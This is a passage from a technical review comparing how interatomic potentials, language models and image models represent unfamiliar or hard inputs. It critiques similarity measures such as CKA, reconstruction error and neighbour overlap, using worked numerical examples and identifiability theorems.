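The MIT group's averaging over atoms could make models look alike on large molecules even if nothing has gone wrong inside the models. Suppose that each atom's embedding is the sum of a part fixed by its element and a part that depends on its surroundings. The first parts average to a description of the molecule's composition. The second parts partly cancel, and if they vary independently from atom to atom, the spread of their average falls in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of atoms, so it is five times smaller for 100 atoms than for four.

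The averages from any two models would then approach functions of the same composition, and global agreement would rise with molecular size. The surroundings of atoms in a real molecule aren't independent, so the cancellation will be weaker, but the effect is in the same direction as the reported change. Potentials such as MACE calculate an energy for each atom and add these up, so only the researchers do the averaging. The Orb models average over the atoms before they predict the energy, so a loss of detail in the average could also affect their predictions.

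Comparing small and large molecules within OMol25 would help to show whether the agreement comes from averaging or from a lack of coverage. If it comes from averaging, agreement should rise with the number of atoms for all models, including any that predict the energies well. Otherwise, agreement should vary with the models' errors.

### Is the information missing?

The MIT group inferred from the models' similarity to one another and their large energy errors that the OMol25 embeddings were missing information. It did not train probes to read chemical properties from the embeddings, and both observations could also occur if the embeddings contained the information.

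Suppose an embedding entry is zero for every training crystal but varies between molecules and helps to predict their energies. Training does not teach the output layer how to use this entry, so the model will predict the molecules' energies badly even though its embedding describes them well. A new output layer trained on molecules could correct the error. Several models of the same architecture might share such an unused entry.

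Some of the measured error may also come from the reference energies. Most of the potentials were trained on calculations that used an approximation called PBE, whereas the OMol25 energies come from a more elaborate one, ωB97M-V. Subtracting a linear fit to the element counts cannot remove all of the difference, because the fit assigns the same energy to two isomers, which contain the same atoms in different arrangements. If PBE puts two isomers 0.3 eV apart and ωB97M-V puts them 0.1 eV apart, a model that reproduced PBE perfectly would still get the gap wrong by 0.2 eV.

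The error formula also uses total energies, so a model can have larger errors on larger molecules even if it is just as accurate per atom. An error of 0.01 eV per atom comes to 0.1 eV for a molecule of ten atoms and 1 eV for one of 100. The size of the error is therefore a poor measure of how much information the potentials' embeddings have lost, although the potentials may still handle OMol25 badly.

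UMA can help test whether the other models fail because of gaps in their training data, since its own training data include OMol25. If those gaps are the cause, UMA should predict these energies well. Its embeddings should also contain information that the other models' embeddings lack, so Δ(UMA → other) should be low and Δ(other → UMA) high. The conclusion that "almost all" models fail is consistent with UMA being an exception, but it does not establish that UMA is one or that training coverage is the reason.

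Even if UMA were a clear exception, the reason would be hard to identify. UMA learned from energies calculated in the same way as the OMol25 labels, so it avoids the mismatch that affects other models. UMA Medium also has about 1.4 billion parameters, nearly nine times as many as the next largest potential on the list. Comparing UMA Small with eSEN would be a closer match, because UMA is built on eSEN's architecture and the eSEN models on the list learned only from materials.

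### Reconstructing one model from another

Chorna, Tisi and colleagues at EPFL (2026) used a different kind of measurement and drew nearly the opposite conclusion about agreement. In *Comparing the latent features of universal machine-learning interatomic potentials*, they tested how well one model's embeddings could predict another's, atom by atom, across four leading potentials: MACE-MP-0b3, PET-MAD, DPA-3.1 and UMA-S-1P1.

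First, they centred each model's embeddings and scaled them to have a total variance of 1. They then used most of their data to find the linear map *P* that best turns the embeddings *f* of one model into the embeddings *g* of another. The global feature reconstruction error is the error that remains on *n* test atoms:

GFRE(*f* → *g*) = √[(1/*n*) Σ ‖*g*(*xᵢ*) − *P f*(*xᵢ*)‖²].

A value of 0 means *f* contains everything in *g* in a linearly readable form, and a value of 1 means the map does no better than guessing the average. The local version, LFRE, fits a separate linear map around each test atom, using only the atom's nearest neighbours in *f*, so it can follow a curved relationship that a single linear map would miss.

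The test atoms came from MAD, a deliberately varied dataset that covers 85 elements. Across all pairs of different models, the errors averaged 0.66 globally and 0.37 locally. The averages when each model was the source of the reconstruction were as follows.

| Source model | Training structures | Entries per embedding | Global error | Local error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACE-MP-0b3 | 1.58 million | 144 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
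| PET-MAD | 0.096 million | 512 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| DPA-3.1 | 163 million | 240 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| UMA-S-1P1 | 569 million | 128 | 0.68 | 0.44 |

Chorna and colleagues conclude that the models encode chemical space in significantly different ways. They find this unsurprising because the training task constrains the embeddings only weakly. A model could in principle store the energy in one entry of the embedding and fill the others with unrelated facts about the structure.

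The errors look less severe as shares of variance. Because the total variance is 1, the square of the error is the share left unexplained. A global error of 0.66 leaves 44% unexplained, and a local error of 0.37 leaves about 14%. By the local measure, most of the variation in one model's embeddings is predictable from another's. The models share a good deal, but a single linear map misses much of it.

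PET-MAD reconstructed the other models best, though its training set was by far the smallest. It was trained on MAD, which also supplied the test atoms, so the group repeated the comparison on sAlex. PET-MAD again did best, with average errors of 0.53 and 0.30. The group concludes that a small but varied dataset can represent much of the space covered by far larger ones. That may be right, but PET-MAD also has the longest embeddings, with 512 entries against 128 for UMA. A linear map with more inputs has more ways to fit its target, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training data's quality.

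The group also compared versions of MACE trained on four different datasets. Their average errors were only 0.31 and 0.12, about half or less of the errors between the four main models. Changing the architecture and the data together made a much larger difference than changing the data alone. This seems to contradict the MIT result that training data matter more than architecture on familiar materials, but MAD may be closer to the unfamiliar inputs, on which the MIT group also found that architecture dominates. MAD includes many kinds of structure that are rare in the training data of MACE-MP and other materials models.

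The EPFL results may help explain why MACE-OFF was accurate in the MIT study but aligned poorly with the other models. On organic structures, MACE-MP's representation reconstructed MACE-OFF's almost perfectly, with a global error of 0.02, while the error in the other direction was 0.36. This suggests that MACE-OFF encodes a subset of what a materials model encodes, which a symmetric score would show only as disagreement. Such a subset can be enough for accurate predictions on a narrow range of molecules.

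The second result concerns UMA, which combines several sets of weights in proportions that depend on the chosen task. The MIT group used UMA's materials task for OMat24 and its molecular task for OMol25. When Chorna and colleagues gave UMA the same atoms under different tasks, the embeddings changed considerably. Even the materials task's embeddings, which reconstructed the others best, had average errors of 0.49 and 0.34, well above those between the MACE versions. Any change in UMA's embeddings between OMat24 and OMol25 therefore reflects both the new inputs and the different weights.

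The EPFL group also examined what averaging over atoms discards. It built longer descriptions of each structure by adding statistics of how the atoms' embeddings vary, such as their spread and skewness, up to eight orders. Each added order contributed information that could not be reconstructed from the shorter descriptions. When the group compared the four models using all eight orders, the average errors rose to 0.87 globally and 0.83 locally. In two-dimensional maps made from averages alone, the models had loosely similar patterns, which largely disappeared when the group added the higher orders. These models may thus look most alike when described by averages, which the MIT group used throughout.

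### The Imperial study

Li and Walsh (2025), in *Platonic representation of foundation machine learning interatomic potentials*, compared seven potentials on 282,847 atoms from 27,136 crystals. Three were small, medium and large versions of MACE-MP-0, and two were versions of Orb V3. The others were MACE and SevenNet models trained on OMat24. The embeddings differ in length and orientation, so Li and Walsh described each atom by its similarity to a fixed set of reference atoms, called anchors. For an embedding *e* and anchors *a*₁ to *a*ₖ, the new description is

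*z* = [cos(*e*, *a*₁), cos(*e*, *a*₂), …, cos(*e*, *a*ₖ)].

Every model uses the same atoms as anchors, so the *k*-th entry of a description has the same meaning in all of them. The descriptions became stable with about 100 anchors, and all seven models arranged the elements similarly, with families such as the halogens close together.

The numerical scores were more mixed. Li and Walsh rotated one model's descriptions to match another's as closely as possible, and obtained global scores above 0.86 (out of 1) between the MACE variants. But the neighbour score was below 0.38 for every pair, and close to zero between the Orb models and those with built-in rotational symmetry.

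The neighbour score is stricter than the one most studies use. It divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct neighbours in the two lists combined. If two models share a fraction *s* of their neighbours, the score is *s*/(2 − *s*), so a score of 0.38 means that they share about 55%. Using anchors also lowered the score, which was considerably higher for the original embeddings. The anchors came from clusters in the smallest MACE model, and this choice may have favoured the other MACE models over Orb.

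As a control, Li and Walsh ran the same procedure on a MACE model with random weights and found no recognisable chemical pattern. They conclude that the common arrangement comes from learning, not from the architecture or the anchors. They ran this control only on MACE and judged it from a two-dimensional map, but the result still makes it unlikely that the anchors alone create the pattern.

The arrangement that the models share can be coarse. They represented a material as a whole fairly similarly, but differed in how they represented the distinction between two forms of one material. Within each model, the average description of the atoms was almost the same for two titanium dioxide crystals with different structures, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. The small difference between the two averages varied across models. The similarity between that difference in the largest MACE model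 and in the other six ranged from 0.14 to 0.47. For a complex sodium oxide as a whole, by contrast, most models had a similarity of about 0.8 or more with the largest MACE model.

Imperial presented the study, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026, as evidence of convergence. In the announcement, *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials*, Kakar describes the models' geometric patterns as "strikingly consistent". This description is fair for the broad arrangement of the elements, but not for the local neighbourhoods.

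Li and Walsh also observed a loss of representation directly in one experiment, in which they continued to train a MACE model on copper alone and tracked its embeddings of gold atoms. The gold embeddings moved toward the origin, and the model wrongly predicted that two gold atoms would repel each other at every distance tested. When the model kept a separate output for its original task during the extra training, the gold embeddings stayed near their old positions and the predictions remained correct. However, this experiment changed the model's weights, whereas the MIT group gave new inputs to models with fixed weights.

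### Why the three results differ

The three studies used different scores, and a small example shows how much that matters. Suppose that two independent properties of a molecule, *u* and *v*, each have a variance of 1. One model encodes them as (10*u*, *v*) and another as (*u*, 10*v*). Either embedding can be turned into the other by rescaling its entries, so the reconstruction error is 0 in both directions. But neighbours in the first model are mostly molecules with similar *u*, while neighbours in the second have similar *v*. CKA is

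200 / 10,001 = 0.02.

The two models have exactly the same information and almost no measured alignment.

The choice of score may also explain why two of the studies got different results for the small, medium and large versions of MACE-MP-0. Chorna and colleagues found that these models reconstruct one another almost perfectly, whereas Li and Walsh found that they share at most about half of their neighbours. The studies also used different test structures, so the score may not be the only cause.

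| Study | Main comparison | What it compared | Main scores | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edamadaka and colleagues | 33 trained potentials, among other models | averages over atoms, for materials and molecules | CKNNA, distance correlation, information imbalance | broad agreement on unfamiliar molecules |
| Chorna and colleagues | four potentials | single atoms from varied structures | reconstruction error | substantial differences |
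| Li and Walsh | seven potentials | single atoms from crystals | rotation fit and neighbour overlap, using anchors | similar overall arrangement, different neighbours |

The MIT and Imperial groups disagree most about Orb V3. The MIT group found that versions trained to approximate rotational symmetry align strongly with MACE, but the Imperial group found almost no shared neighbours. Much of this difference could arise because the MIT group compared embeddings averaged over atoms, while the Imperial group compared embeddings of single atoms. In a crystal, several atoms may occupy equivalent positions that differ only by a rotation. MACE gives these atoms the same embedding, so they are one another's nearest neighbours, while Orb gives them slightly different embeddings. This lowers the neighbour overlap for single atoms, but it need not affect which crystals have similar average embeddings.

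The measurements are consistent with models that organise matter similarly at a coarse level and differ in finer detail. They also show why measuring agreement between models is a poor substitute for directly testing what information their representations contain. Stepurko and Laulainen (2026), in *Out-of-training properties in frozen interatomic potential embeddings are decodable*, ran such a test on 154,875 crystals. They froze Orb V3 and UMA Small, trained probes on the models' embeddings of 80% of the crystals, and used the probes to predict nine properties of the rest.

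The models were not trained to predict five of the properties. One of these was the band gap, which separates metals from insulators. The probes explained 89% of its variance with Orb and 91% with UMA, compared with 70% for a baseline that used only composition. For the density of magnetic moments, the probes improved on the baseline only slightly, from 82% to about 84%. The embeddings therefore contain more information than the models needed to predict energies and forces, but how much more depends on the property.

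Stepurko and Laulainen also trained a linear predictor on one model's embeddings and applied it to the other model's embeddings after a learned linear transformation. The predictor kept most of its accuracy, even though the two models placed different atoms close together. Real models can therefore share useful information despite having different neighbours, as in the small example above.

Probes may recover a property from a representation but estimate it too imprecisely to be useful. For energy above hull, a measure of a crystal's stability, the probes explained about 95% of the variance, but their typical errors were 90 to 103 meV per atom. About 90% of known metastable inorganic crystals lie within 67 meV per atom of stability, so the probes could not reliably separate crystals near that limit.

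These crystals are much closer to the models' training data than OMol25 is, so the result does not refute the MIT group's claim about unfamiliar molecules. A researcher could test that claim with the same method, by training probes to predict the dataset's own energies from the embeddings of some OMol25 molecules and testing them on others. If the probes clearly beat a baseline that uses only composition and size, the embeddings contain structural information that the original output layers do not use. If they do not, the probes cannot recover that information from the averaged embeddings, and repeating the test on the embeddings of individual atoms would show whether the averaging had removed it.

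## Whether language and image models show the same pattern

The potentials in the MIT study all predict the same quantities from the same kind of input, so their similarity on unfamiliar molecules could be specific to them. Language models show a somewhat similar pattern on hard problems, but hard problems are not necessarily unfamiliar. Studies of image models test unfamiliar inputs more directly and mostly find the opposite.

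### Agreement on problems that language models fail

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 16 language models from eight families on 800 problems, 200 from each of four benchmarks: GSM8K (mathematical word problems), ARC-Challenge (science), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation of a text). The main results come from 14 of the models, which have 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. For each problem, they recorded the hidden state at the last token of the prompt and counted how many of the 14 models answered correctly.

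The models' representations were more similar on hard problems than on easy ones. CKA averaged 0.897 across the 91 pairs of models on the 201 problems that at most four models solved, and 0.830 on the 224 problems that at least ten solved. Nearest-neighbour overlap was also higher on the hard problems, at 0.645 against 0.584. The CKA gap was about the same in a check with two models of about 70 billion parameters. The difference was absent in early layers and largest near the end of the network. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis suggests the opposite pattern, with models agreeing most where they represent the world well.

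Models could also have similar representations and still give different answers. CKA averaged 0.951 on problems where the two models in a pair answered differently and 0.906 on problems where they gave the same answer.

The gap between hard and easy problems ranged from 0.110 on ARC-Challenge and 0.084 on TruthfulQA to only 0.007 on HellaSwag. On GSM8K it reversed, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed must compute in similar ways, but they acknowledge forming this explanation after seeing the result. The explanation also doesn't fit well with hidden states recorded before the model writes its answer, when the model may still have much of the arithmetic to do.

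The four gaps average only 0.02, less than a third of the overall gap of 0.067, so much of the overall gap may come from the hard and easy problems having different mixes of benchmarks. Prompts from different benchmarks differ in format and length, which every model is likely to encode, and CKA gives heavy weight to such coarse differences. *Dogs aren't Cars* makes a similar criticism of work on images. When a test set spans many categories, CKA mostly measures agreement about the categories and captures little about individual images. In that comparison, the image models with the lowest capacity had the highest CKA.

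The results for single benchmarks avoid this issue, but they use an average of only about 50 hard and 56 easy problems per benchmark. By the formula of Shi and colleagues, two unrelated models, each with an effective rank of 10, would have a CKA of 0.20 by chance on 50 problems, or 0.31 with an effective rank of 15. Chance inflates CKA less for models that already agree closely, but the reported gaps are also small. Gröger and colleagues recommend subtracting the chance level, but Usama and Chang did not. When they repeated the analysis with 50 problems per benchmark instead of 200, the gap on TruthfulQA was no longer statistically significant.

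Neighbour overlap is better evidence, because its chance level is only about 0.02 for both groups of problems. However, Usama and Chang report the same two values for five neighbours and for ten, so at least one pair is probably wrong.

### Diffuse attention and untrained networks

Usama and Chang propose that hard problems make the models' attention more diffuse. An attention head gives each token of the prompt a weight *aᵢ*, with the weights adding up to 1, and combines information from the tokens in those proportions. The entropy of the weights is

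*H* = −Σ *aᵢ* log *aᵢ*,

which is 0 if one token has all the weight and log *n* if *n* tokens share it equally. A head with high entropy roughly averages the prompt, so its output depends less on what a particular model has learned to pick out. In all six models that Usama and Chang examined, entropy was higher on problems that fewer models solved, with correlations of 0.41 to 0.48 in size.

These correlations leave about four fifths of the variation in entropy unexplained, and problem length could account for some of the rest. Attention spread equally over 50 tokens has an entropy of 3.9, which rises to 5.3 for 200 tokens. Longer problems may therefore have higher entropy even if attention is no less selective, and Usama and Chang do not report a correction for length.

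A comparison with untrained networks supports the idea that averaging can make models look alike. Versions of the models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864, higher than the 0.612 of the trained models. One likely reason is that an untrained language model gives every token a random vector and spreads its attention almost evenly. Long random vectors are nearly perpendicular, so if *pₜ* and *qₜ* are the shares of token *t* in two prompts, the inner product of their representations is roughly

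⟨*f*(*x*), *f*(*y*)⟩ ≈ constant × Σ *pₜqₜ*.

The sum measures how many tokens the prompts have in common, so two untrained networks with different random weights would have nearly the same kernel if they split text into similar tokens. The MIT group's averaging over atoms could have a similar effect.

Usama and Chang's other results cast doubt on their conclusion that training makes language models less alike. The trained models had a CKA of 0.944 in their middle layers and 0.917 in deep layers, both higher than the untrained score. The figure of 0.612 must include other layers, which they do not specify. The comparison does show that models can reach a CKA above 0.8 without any knowledge of language.

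They describe the shared representations of failed problems as uninformative, but did not test whether a problem's content could be recovered from those representations. Their probes instead predicted whether a model would answer correctly. A probe trained on one model predicted another model's success with 66% accuracy, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome.

The study also did not measure how familiar the problems were. This matters for TruthfulQA, whose questions are hard because people often repeat the false answers. A model may fail them because its training text contained the misconception many times. If several models learned the same misconception, they would be agreeing on familiar material. The study is therefore good evidence that models can agree where they fail, but weak evidence about inputs outside their training data.

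### Sparser representations of harder inputs

Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, examined language models one at a time. They found that the last hidden state becomes sparser as tasks get harder, meaning that a few of its entries account for more of its total size. Their main measure, Top-*k* Energy, is the share of the sum of squares that comes from the largest *k*% of entries:

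*S*(*h*) = Σ_{largest *k*%} *hᵢ*² / Σ_{all} *hᵢ*².

Suppose a hidden state has ten entries, one equal to 3 and nine equal to 1. The square of the largest entry is 9 and the squares sum to 18, so Top-10% Energy is 0.5. If all ten entries were equal, it would be 0.1. Multiplying every entry by the same nonzero number doesn't change Top-10% Energy, so it does not detect shrinkage.

Jin and colleagues made tasks harder in four ways. They used more difficult mathematics problems, added wrong options to multiple-choice questions (from 10 options to 15 and 20), supplied statements that contradicted what the models had learned, and lengthened the background text from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. Average sparsity rose in all four cases. The models had to answer without reasoning in writing, because the pattern was less stable when they did.

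On MATH-500, a set of 500 problems at five levels of difficulty, several measures of sparsity in the model Qwen2.5-7B had correlations with level above 0.89 in absolute value. These correlations appear to use averages for each level, which hide the variation between problems. On DeepMath-103K, a larger collection with finer difficulty scores, the correlation between a problem's difficulty and its Top-10% Energy was 0.27 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 0.13 for one with 3 billion, so difficulty explained about 7% and 2% of the variation. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the effect is noisy for single inputs. The effect was clearest in the last layer, and the correlation was slightly negative in the eighth layer of the smaller model.

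Jin and colleagues came closest to testing unfamiliarity in a small experiment with simple questions, such as what colour mangoes are inside. Before each question they placed a related fact, an irrelevant fact, a false statement or a random word.

| Text before the question | Top-5% Energy |
|---|---|
| related fact | 0.57 |
| irrelevant fact | 0.58 |
| false statement | 0.60 |
| random word | 0.76 |

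The question stays the same, so the large rise in sparsity for a random word probably comes more from the prompt's oddness than from the question's difficulty. A lone word is also shorter than a sentence, but length is an unlikely explanation because longer prompts produced sparser representations in the experiment with background text.

### Familiarity in a toy model

Jin and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on an artificial knowledge graph so that they could control what the models had seen. The graph consists of facts such as "Q12 P5 Q40", in which relation P5 links entity Q12 to entity Q40. Rules allow some facts to be deduced from others. For example, if P1 links *x* to *y* and P2 links *y* to *z*, a rule may state that P3 links *x* to *z*. The models had to supply the last entity of each fact. The easy test used facts from the training data, and the two harder tests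 used facts that the models had not seen but could deduce.

In the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, accuracy after 2,500 training steps was 81% on the easy test, 63% on the medium test and 38% on the hard test. Top-5% Energy rose with difficulty as predicted, from 29.6% to 29.8% to 30.1%, but the differences are tiny, and the smaller models showed no clear trend. Unlike the medium test, the hard test used facts that followed from short rules, which often allowed several correct answers to the same question. Ambiguity rather than unfamiliarity could therefore explain both the lower accuracy and the sparser representations.

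Over a longer run, the representations of training facts changed in two phases. Top-5% Energy rose from 0.275 to about 0.318 in the first 1,300 steps, as accuracy climbed from about 10% to above 60%. It then fell to 0.278 by step 5,000, while accuracy remained high. Jin and colleagues interpret this as the model first selecting a few useful features, then consolidating by spreading information about familiar inputs over many entries. Unfamiliar inputs miss most of the second phase, so their representations remain sparser.

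This account is plausible, but density alone cannot be a sign of familiarity, because the untrained model had never seen the facts and still represented them slightly more densely than the model did at the end of training.

The mathematical argument for the two phases has another gap. It tracks the average absolute size of the representation's entries, which falls when weight decay, a penalty on large weights, shrinks the representation. But shrinking every entry by the same proportion leaves Top-*k* Energy unchanged, so the proof concerns the size of the entries more than their concentration. In the proof, weight decay also causes the first phase, but Jin and colleagues trained the toy model without it.

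Sparse representations can still be informative. Even a code with only one non-zero entry out of 1,000 can identify 1,000 different inputs. Sparse representations can also differ between models, since one model might concentrate on the subject of a question and another on its length. The sparsity study therefore supports the idea that representations change on unfamiliar inputs, but it did not test whether they lose information or become more alike across models.

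Both language studies used open models, mostly from 2024, that are well behind the best models of late 2026. Newer models solve most problems like those Usama and Chang used, so they would collectively fail a different set of problems, and the pattern might also be different.

### Image models on unusual images

Image studies have the advantage that a researcher can make a familiar object look unfamiliar without changing the correct answer. Kolling, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Pointwise Representational Similarity*, trained pairs of networks that shared the ResNet-18 architecture and the training images, and differed only in their random starting weights. They then scored each test image separately. If *K̄ᵢ* and *L̄ᵢ* are the rows of the two centred kernels that list image *i*'s similarity to every image in the test set, its score is

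PNKA(*i*) = cos(*K̄ᵢ*, *L̄ᵢ*).

The score is high when both networks place the image in the same position relative to the other images. Most ordinary images scored highly, but about 710 of the 10,000 scored below 0.85, and the two networks disagreed most often about the classes of low-scoring images. Kolling and colleagues also distorted a tenth of the test images, and for several types of distortion, the distorted images scored lower than the ordinary ones. They designed one of these types to fool one of the two networks, which biases that test but not the others. The result fits the common practice of treating disagreement between networks as a warning.

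Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, found the same on a larger scale. They used 17 sets of unusual images, such as sketches, silhouettes, and pictures with false colours or added noise, all showing objects from 16 familiar classes. For each of four architectures, they trained two networks from different starting weights, rotated one network's activations to fit the other's, and measured the correlation between them.

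Early layers agreed as closely on the unusual images as on ordinary ones, but later layers agreed less on the unusual ones. Near the output, agreement was lowest on the sets of images the networks classified least accurately. This is the reverse of the MIT result, in which poor predictions accompanied similar representations.

Kapoor and colleagues also disagree with Usama and Chang about untrained networks. Training increased average agreement by 145% in the first half of the image networks and by 494% in the second half. The different inputs may partly explain the disagreement. Prompts from four benchmarks differ in vocabulary and length, and even random weights preserve those differences, whereas ordinary photographs don't fall into such obvious groups. The studies also measure agreement with different scores, and CKA can be high when two models share only one dominant direction.

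*TL;DR:Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds on out-of-distribution data*, an online replication, repeated part of the analysis by Huh and colleagues on ImageNet-O, a collection of images designed to be out-of-distribution for models trained on ImageNet. It found that alignment scores remained strongly correlated across models. This does not necessarily contradict the finding that image models diverge, because scores can remain correlated when agreement falls. If three pairs of models score 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 on ordinary images and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 on unusual ones, the two sets are perfectly correlated even though every pair agrees only half as much.

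### Images built to expose differences

Some researchers construct unusual images. A model metamer is an image that differs from a reference photograph but produces nearly the same activations in a chosen layer of a network. In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) started from a nearly uniform grey image and adjusted its pixels until the activations matched. They measured the mismatch as ‖*a*′ − *a*‖ / ‖*a*‖, where *a* and *a*′ are the activations for the photograph and the metamer.

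Metamers that matched a late layer of a single network were unrecognisable. Feather and colleagues had reported in 2023 that neither people nor other networks could recognise many such images. This feature collapse is largely specific to one network. The procedure uses only that network, so it does not force the others to respond differently. If all networks ignored the same details, they would all recognise the metamers.

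Matching four convolutional networks at once produced recognisable images, but matching four transformers did not. The convolutional result suggests that those networks share some of the features that people use.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, searched for images on which two classifiers confidently disagree, using four image classifiers trained to resist small, deliberate distortions. They adjusted an image generator until one classifier labeled the image as, for example, a lion and the other labeled it as a race car. They found 1,008 such images, and 60 people then chose between the two classes.

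Each classifier matched people's choices about half the time on images built to make it disagree with another classifier. The average has to be 50%, because the two classifiers give opposite answers on every image and exactly one of them matches any person's choice. Seventeen other classifiers, which were not used to build the images, provide a more informative comparison. They matched people's choices 67.3% of the time on average, while people matched one another 81.3% of the time. But these figures compare only answers, and two networks can give different answers from similar representations.

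*Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) compared how six models represent faces. The models arranged randomly chosen faces so similarly that their layers overlapped on a map of similarities. On sets of faces optimised to separate the same models, every layer's arrangement was clearly distinct from those of the other models. Such searches show that the differences exist, but not how often the models would differ on unusual faces that weren't selected to separate them.

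### What could reconcile the results

| Study | Hard or unusual inputs | Models compared | Change in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edamadaka and colleagues | unfamiliar molecules | same and different architectures | higher over all pairs of inputs, lower among close neighbours |
| Usama and Chang | problems that most models fail | different model families | higher, except in mathematics |
| Kolling and colleagues | distorted images | same architecture, different starting weights | lower |
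| Kapoor and colleagues | sketches, silhouettes, noise and others | same architecture, different starting weights | same in early layers, lower in late ones |

The choice of layer does not explain the conflict. The MIT group used the last hidden layer, and the language models' extra agreement on hard problems was greatest in late layers, which is where the image networks diverged. The difference between global and local scores does not fully explain the conflict either. The MIT group's two scores moved in opposite directions, but both of Usama and Chang's scores rose, and Kapoor and colleagues' global measure, a fitted rotation, fell.

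A better explanation may be how much the test inputs vary in some coarse property that all the models encode. Take the earlier example of two models that share a direction for size and have nine other directions each, and add a second shared direction for the category of an input. With a variance of *s* for size and *c* for category,

CKA = (*c*² + *s*²) / (*c*² + *s*² + 9).

Suppose *c* = 6 and *s* = 1 on familiar inputs, which gives a CKA of 0.80. Suppose unfamiliar inputs reduce *c* to 1 because the models no longer separate the categories well. If the inputs are all about the same size, *s* stays at 1 and CKA falls to 0.18. If their sizes vary enough to make *s* = 9, CKA rises to 0.90, even though the models have lost the same information about categories.

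The molecules in OMol25 vary greatly in size and composition, and the language problems vary in format and length. But many of the unusual image sets show the same 16 classes with one kind of change applied, which leaves fewer coarse differences for the networks to represent similarly. Kolling and colleagues also compared each distorted image with a test set of 90% ordinary images, whereas the MIT group compared unfamiliar molecules only with one another. A distorted image can therefore score poorly because two networks place it among different ordinary images, even if they would arrange a set of distorted images similarly.

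The severity of the shift could also matter. A sketch of a dog still contains edges and shapes that a network learned from photographs, and two networks may use them differently. An input with no familiar features might leave only simple properties to encode, on which the networks would agree. Agreement would then fall and later rise as inputs became less familiar. The image results show no such rise, since agreement was lowest where accuracy was lowest. But even heavily distorted pictures of familiar objects may be a smaller change than moving from inorganic crystals to large organic molecules.

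The findings about architecture add to the conflict. The MIT group found that potentials with similar architectures clustered together on unfamiliar molecules. If architecture alone determined how networks represent unfamiliar inputs, two copies of the same network with different starting weights should agree almost perfectly on those inputs. Both image studies compared such copies and found that they agreed less on distorted images than on ordinary ones. The random starting weights and the course of training must therefore also affect the representation, at least for distorted images.

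## What the training data settle and what they leave open

Networks with different random starting weights represent most ordinary photographs in much the same way, but they can represent a distorted photograph differently. The training task may explain the agreement on familiar inputs, because two models that must give the same answers to the same inputs may be unable to represent those inputs very differently.

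### Models with equal outputs

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved a precise version of this idea. Their theorem covers models that choose among a set of possible outputs, such as the class of an image or the next token of a text. Such a model computes an embedding *f*(*x*) of the input, has a vector *g*(*y*) for each possible output, and gives output *y* the probability

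*p*(*y* | *x*) = exp(*f*(*x*)·*g*(*y*)) / Σ exp(*f*(*x*)·*g*(*y*′)),

where the sum runs over all the possible outputs. Many classifiers and language models have this form. If two of them assign the same probabilities to every input and output, and the outputs are varied enough, then *f*₁(*x*) = *A f*₂(*x*), where the invertible matrix *A* is the same for all inputs. One model's embeddings are then a linear transformation of the other's.

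The proof compares the probabilities of two outputs, *a* and *b*. In their ratio the sum cancels, and the logarithm of the ratio is *f*(*x*)·(*g*(*a*) − *g*(*b*)). Models with equal probabilities have equal ratios, so

*f*₁(*x*)·(*g*₁(*a*) − *g*₁(*b*)) = *f*₂(*x*)·(*g*₂(*a*) − *g*₂(*b*)).

Determining an embedding with *M* entries requires *M* independent equations of this kind, and therefore at least *M* + 1 outputs. Collecting the differences as the rows of two matrices gives *D*₁*f*₁(*x*) = *D*₂*f*₂(*x*), so *f*₁(*x*) = *Af*₂(*x*) with *A* = *D*₁⁻¹*D*₂.

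Suppose a model's embeddings have two entries and its three classes have the vectors (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). If it gives an image the probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, both entries of the embedding must be ln(0.4/0.2) = 0.69. A second model whose class vectors are (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1) needs the embedding (0.35, 0.69) to produce the same probabilities. If the two models agree on every image, the second model's first entry is always half the first model's, so its embeddings are a linear transformation of the first model's. With only two classes, the probabilities would fix only one combination of the two entries, and the entries could vary in any way that kept that combination the same.

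Language models easily meet the condition, since GPT-2 chooses among about 50,000 tokens and its embeddings have far fewer entries. Interatomic potentials fall outside the theorem because an energy is a single number, and many potentials calculate forces only from how that energy changes as the atoms move. Even a perfect match in energy would leave most of an embedding undetermined, which is consistent with the large differences that Chorna and colleagues found between potentials.

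A linear transformation can also stretch some directions and shrink others, so the theorem does not guarantee shared neighbours or a high CKA. The two models in the earlier example, which encode the same properties as (10*u*, *v*) and (*u*, 10*v*), are related by a linear transformation, as the theorem concludes, but their CKA is 0.02.

The theorem applies only to the last layer before the output. Roeder and colleagues tested this on four sizes of GPT-2 with about 2,000 sentences and found that the last hidden layers were more closely related across models than three earlier layers. They used canonical correlation, which finds the linear combinations of two models' embedding entries that correlate most strongly. The correlations average 1 when the embeddings are linear transformations of each other. Herbst and colleagues did not find that the final layers of image and language models were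 more closely related than earlier ones, but those models do not share a set of outputs.

### Models with nearly equal outputs

Real models never match exactly, and a small mismatch in the outputs can hide a large one in the embeddings. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved this for the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure of how far one set of probabilities *p* is from another set *q*:

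KL = Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*).

Suppose one model gives a picture the probabilities 0.998 for cat, 0.0019 for dog and 0.0001 for truck, and another model swaps the last two. The KL divergence between them is only 0.005, because unlikely outputs have little weight. But the ratio of dog to truck is 19 in one model and 1/19 in the other, and these ratios determine the embeddings in the proof above.

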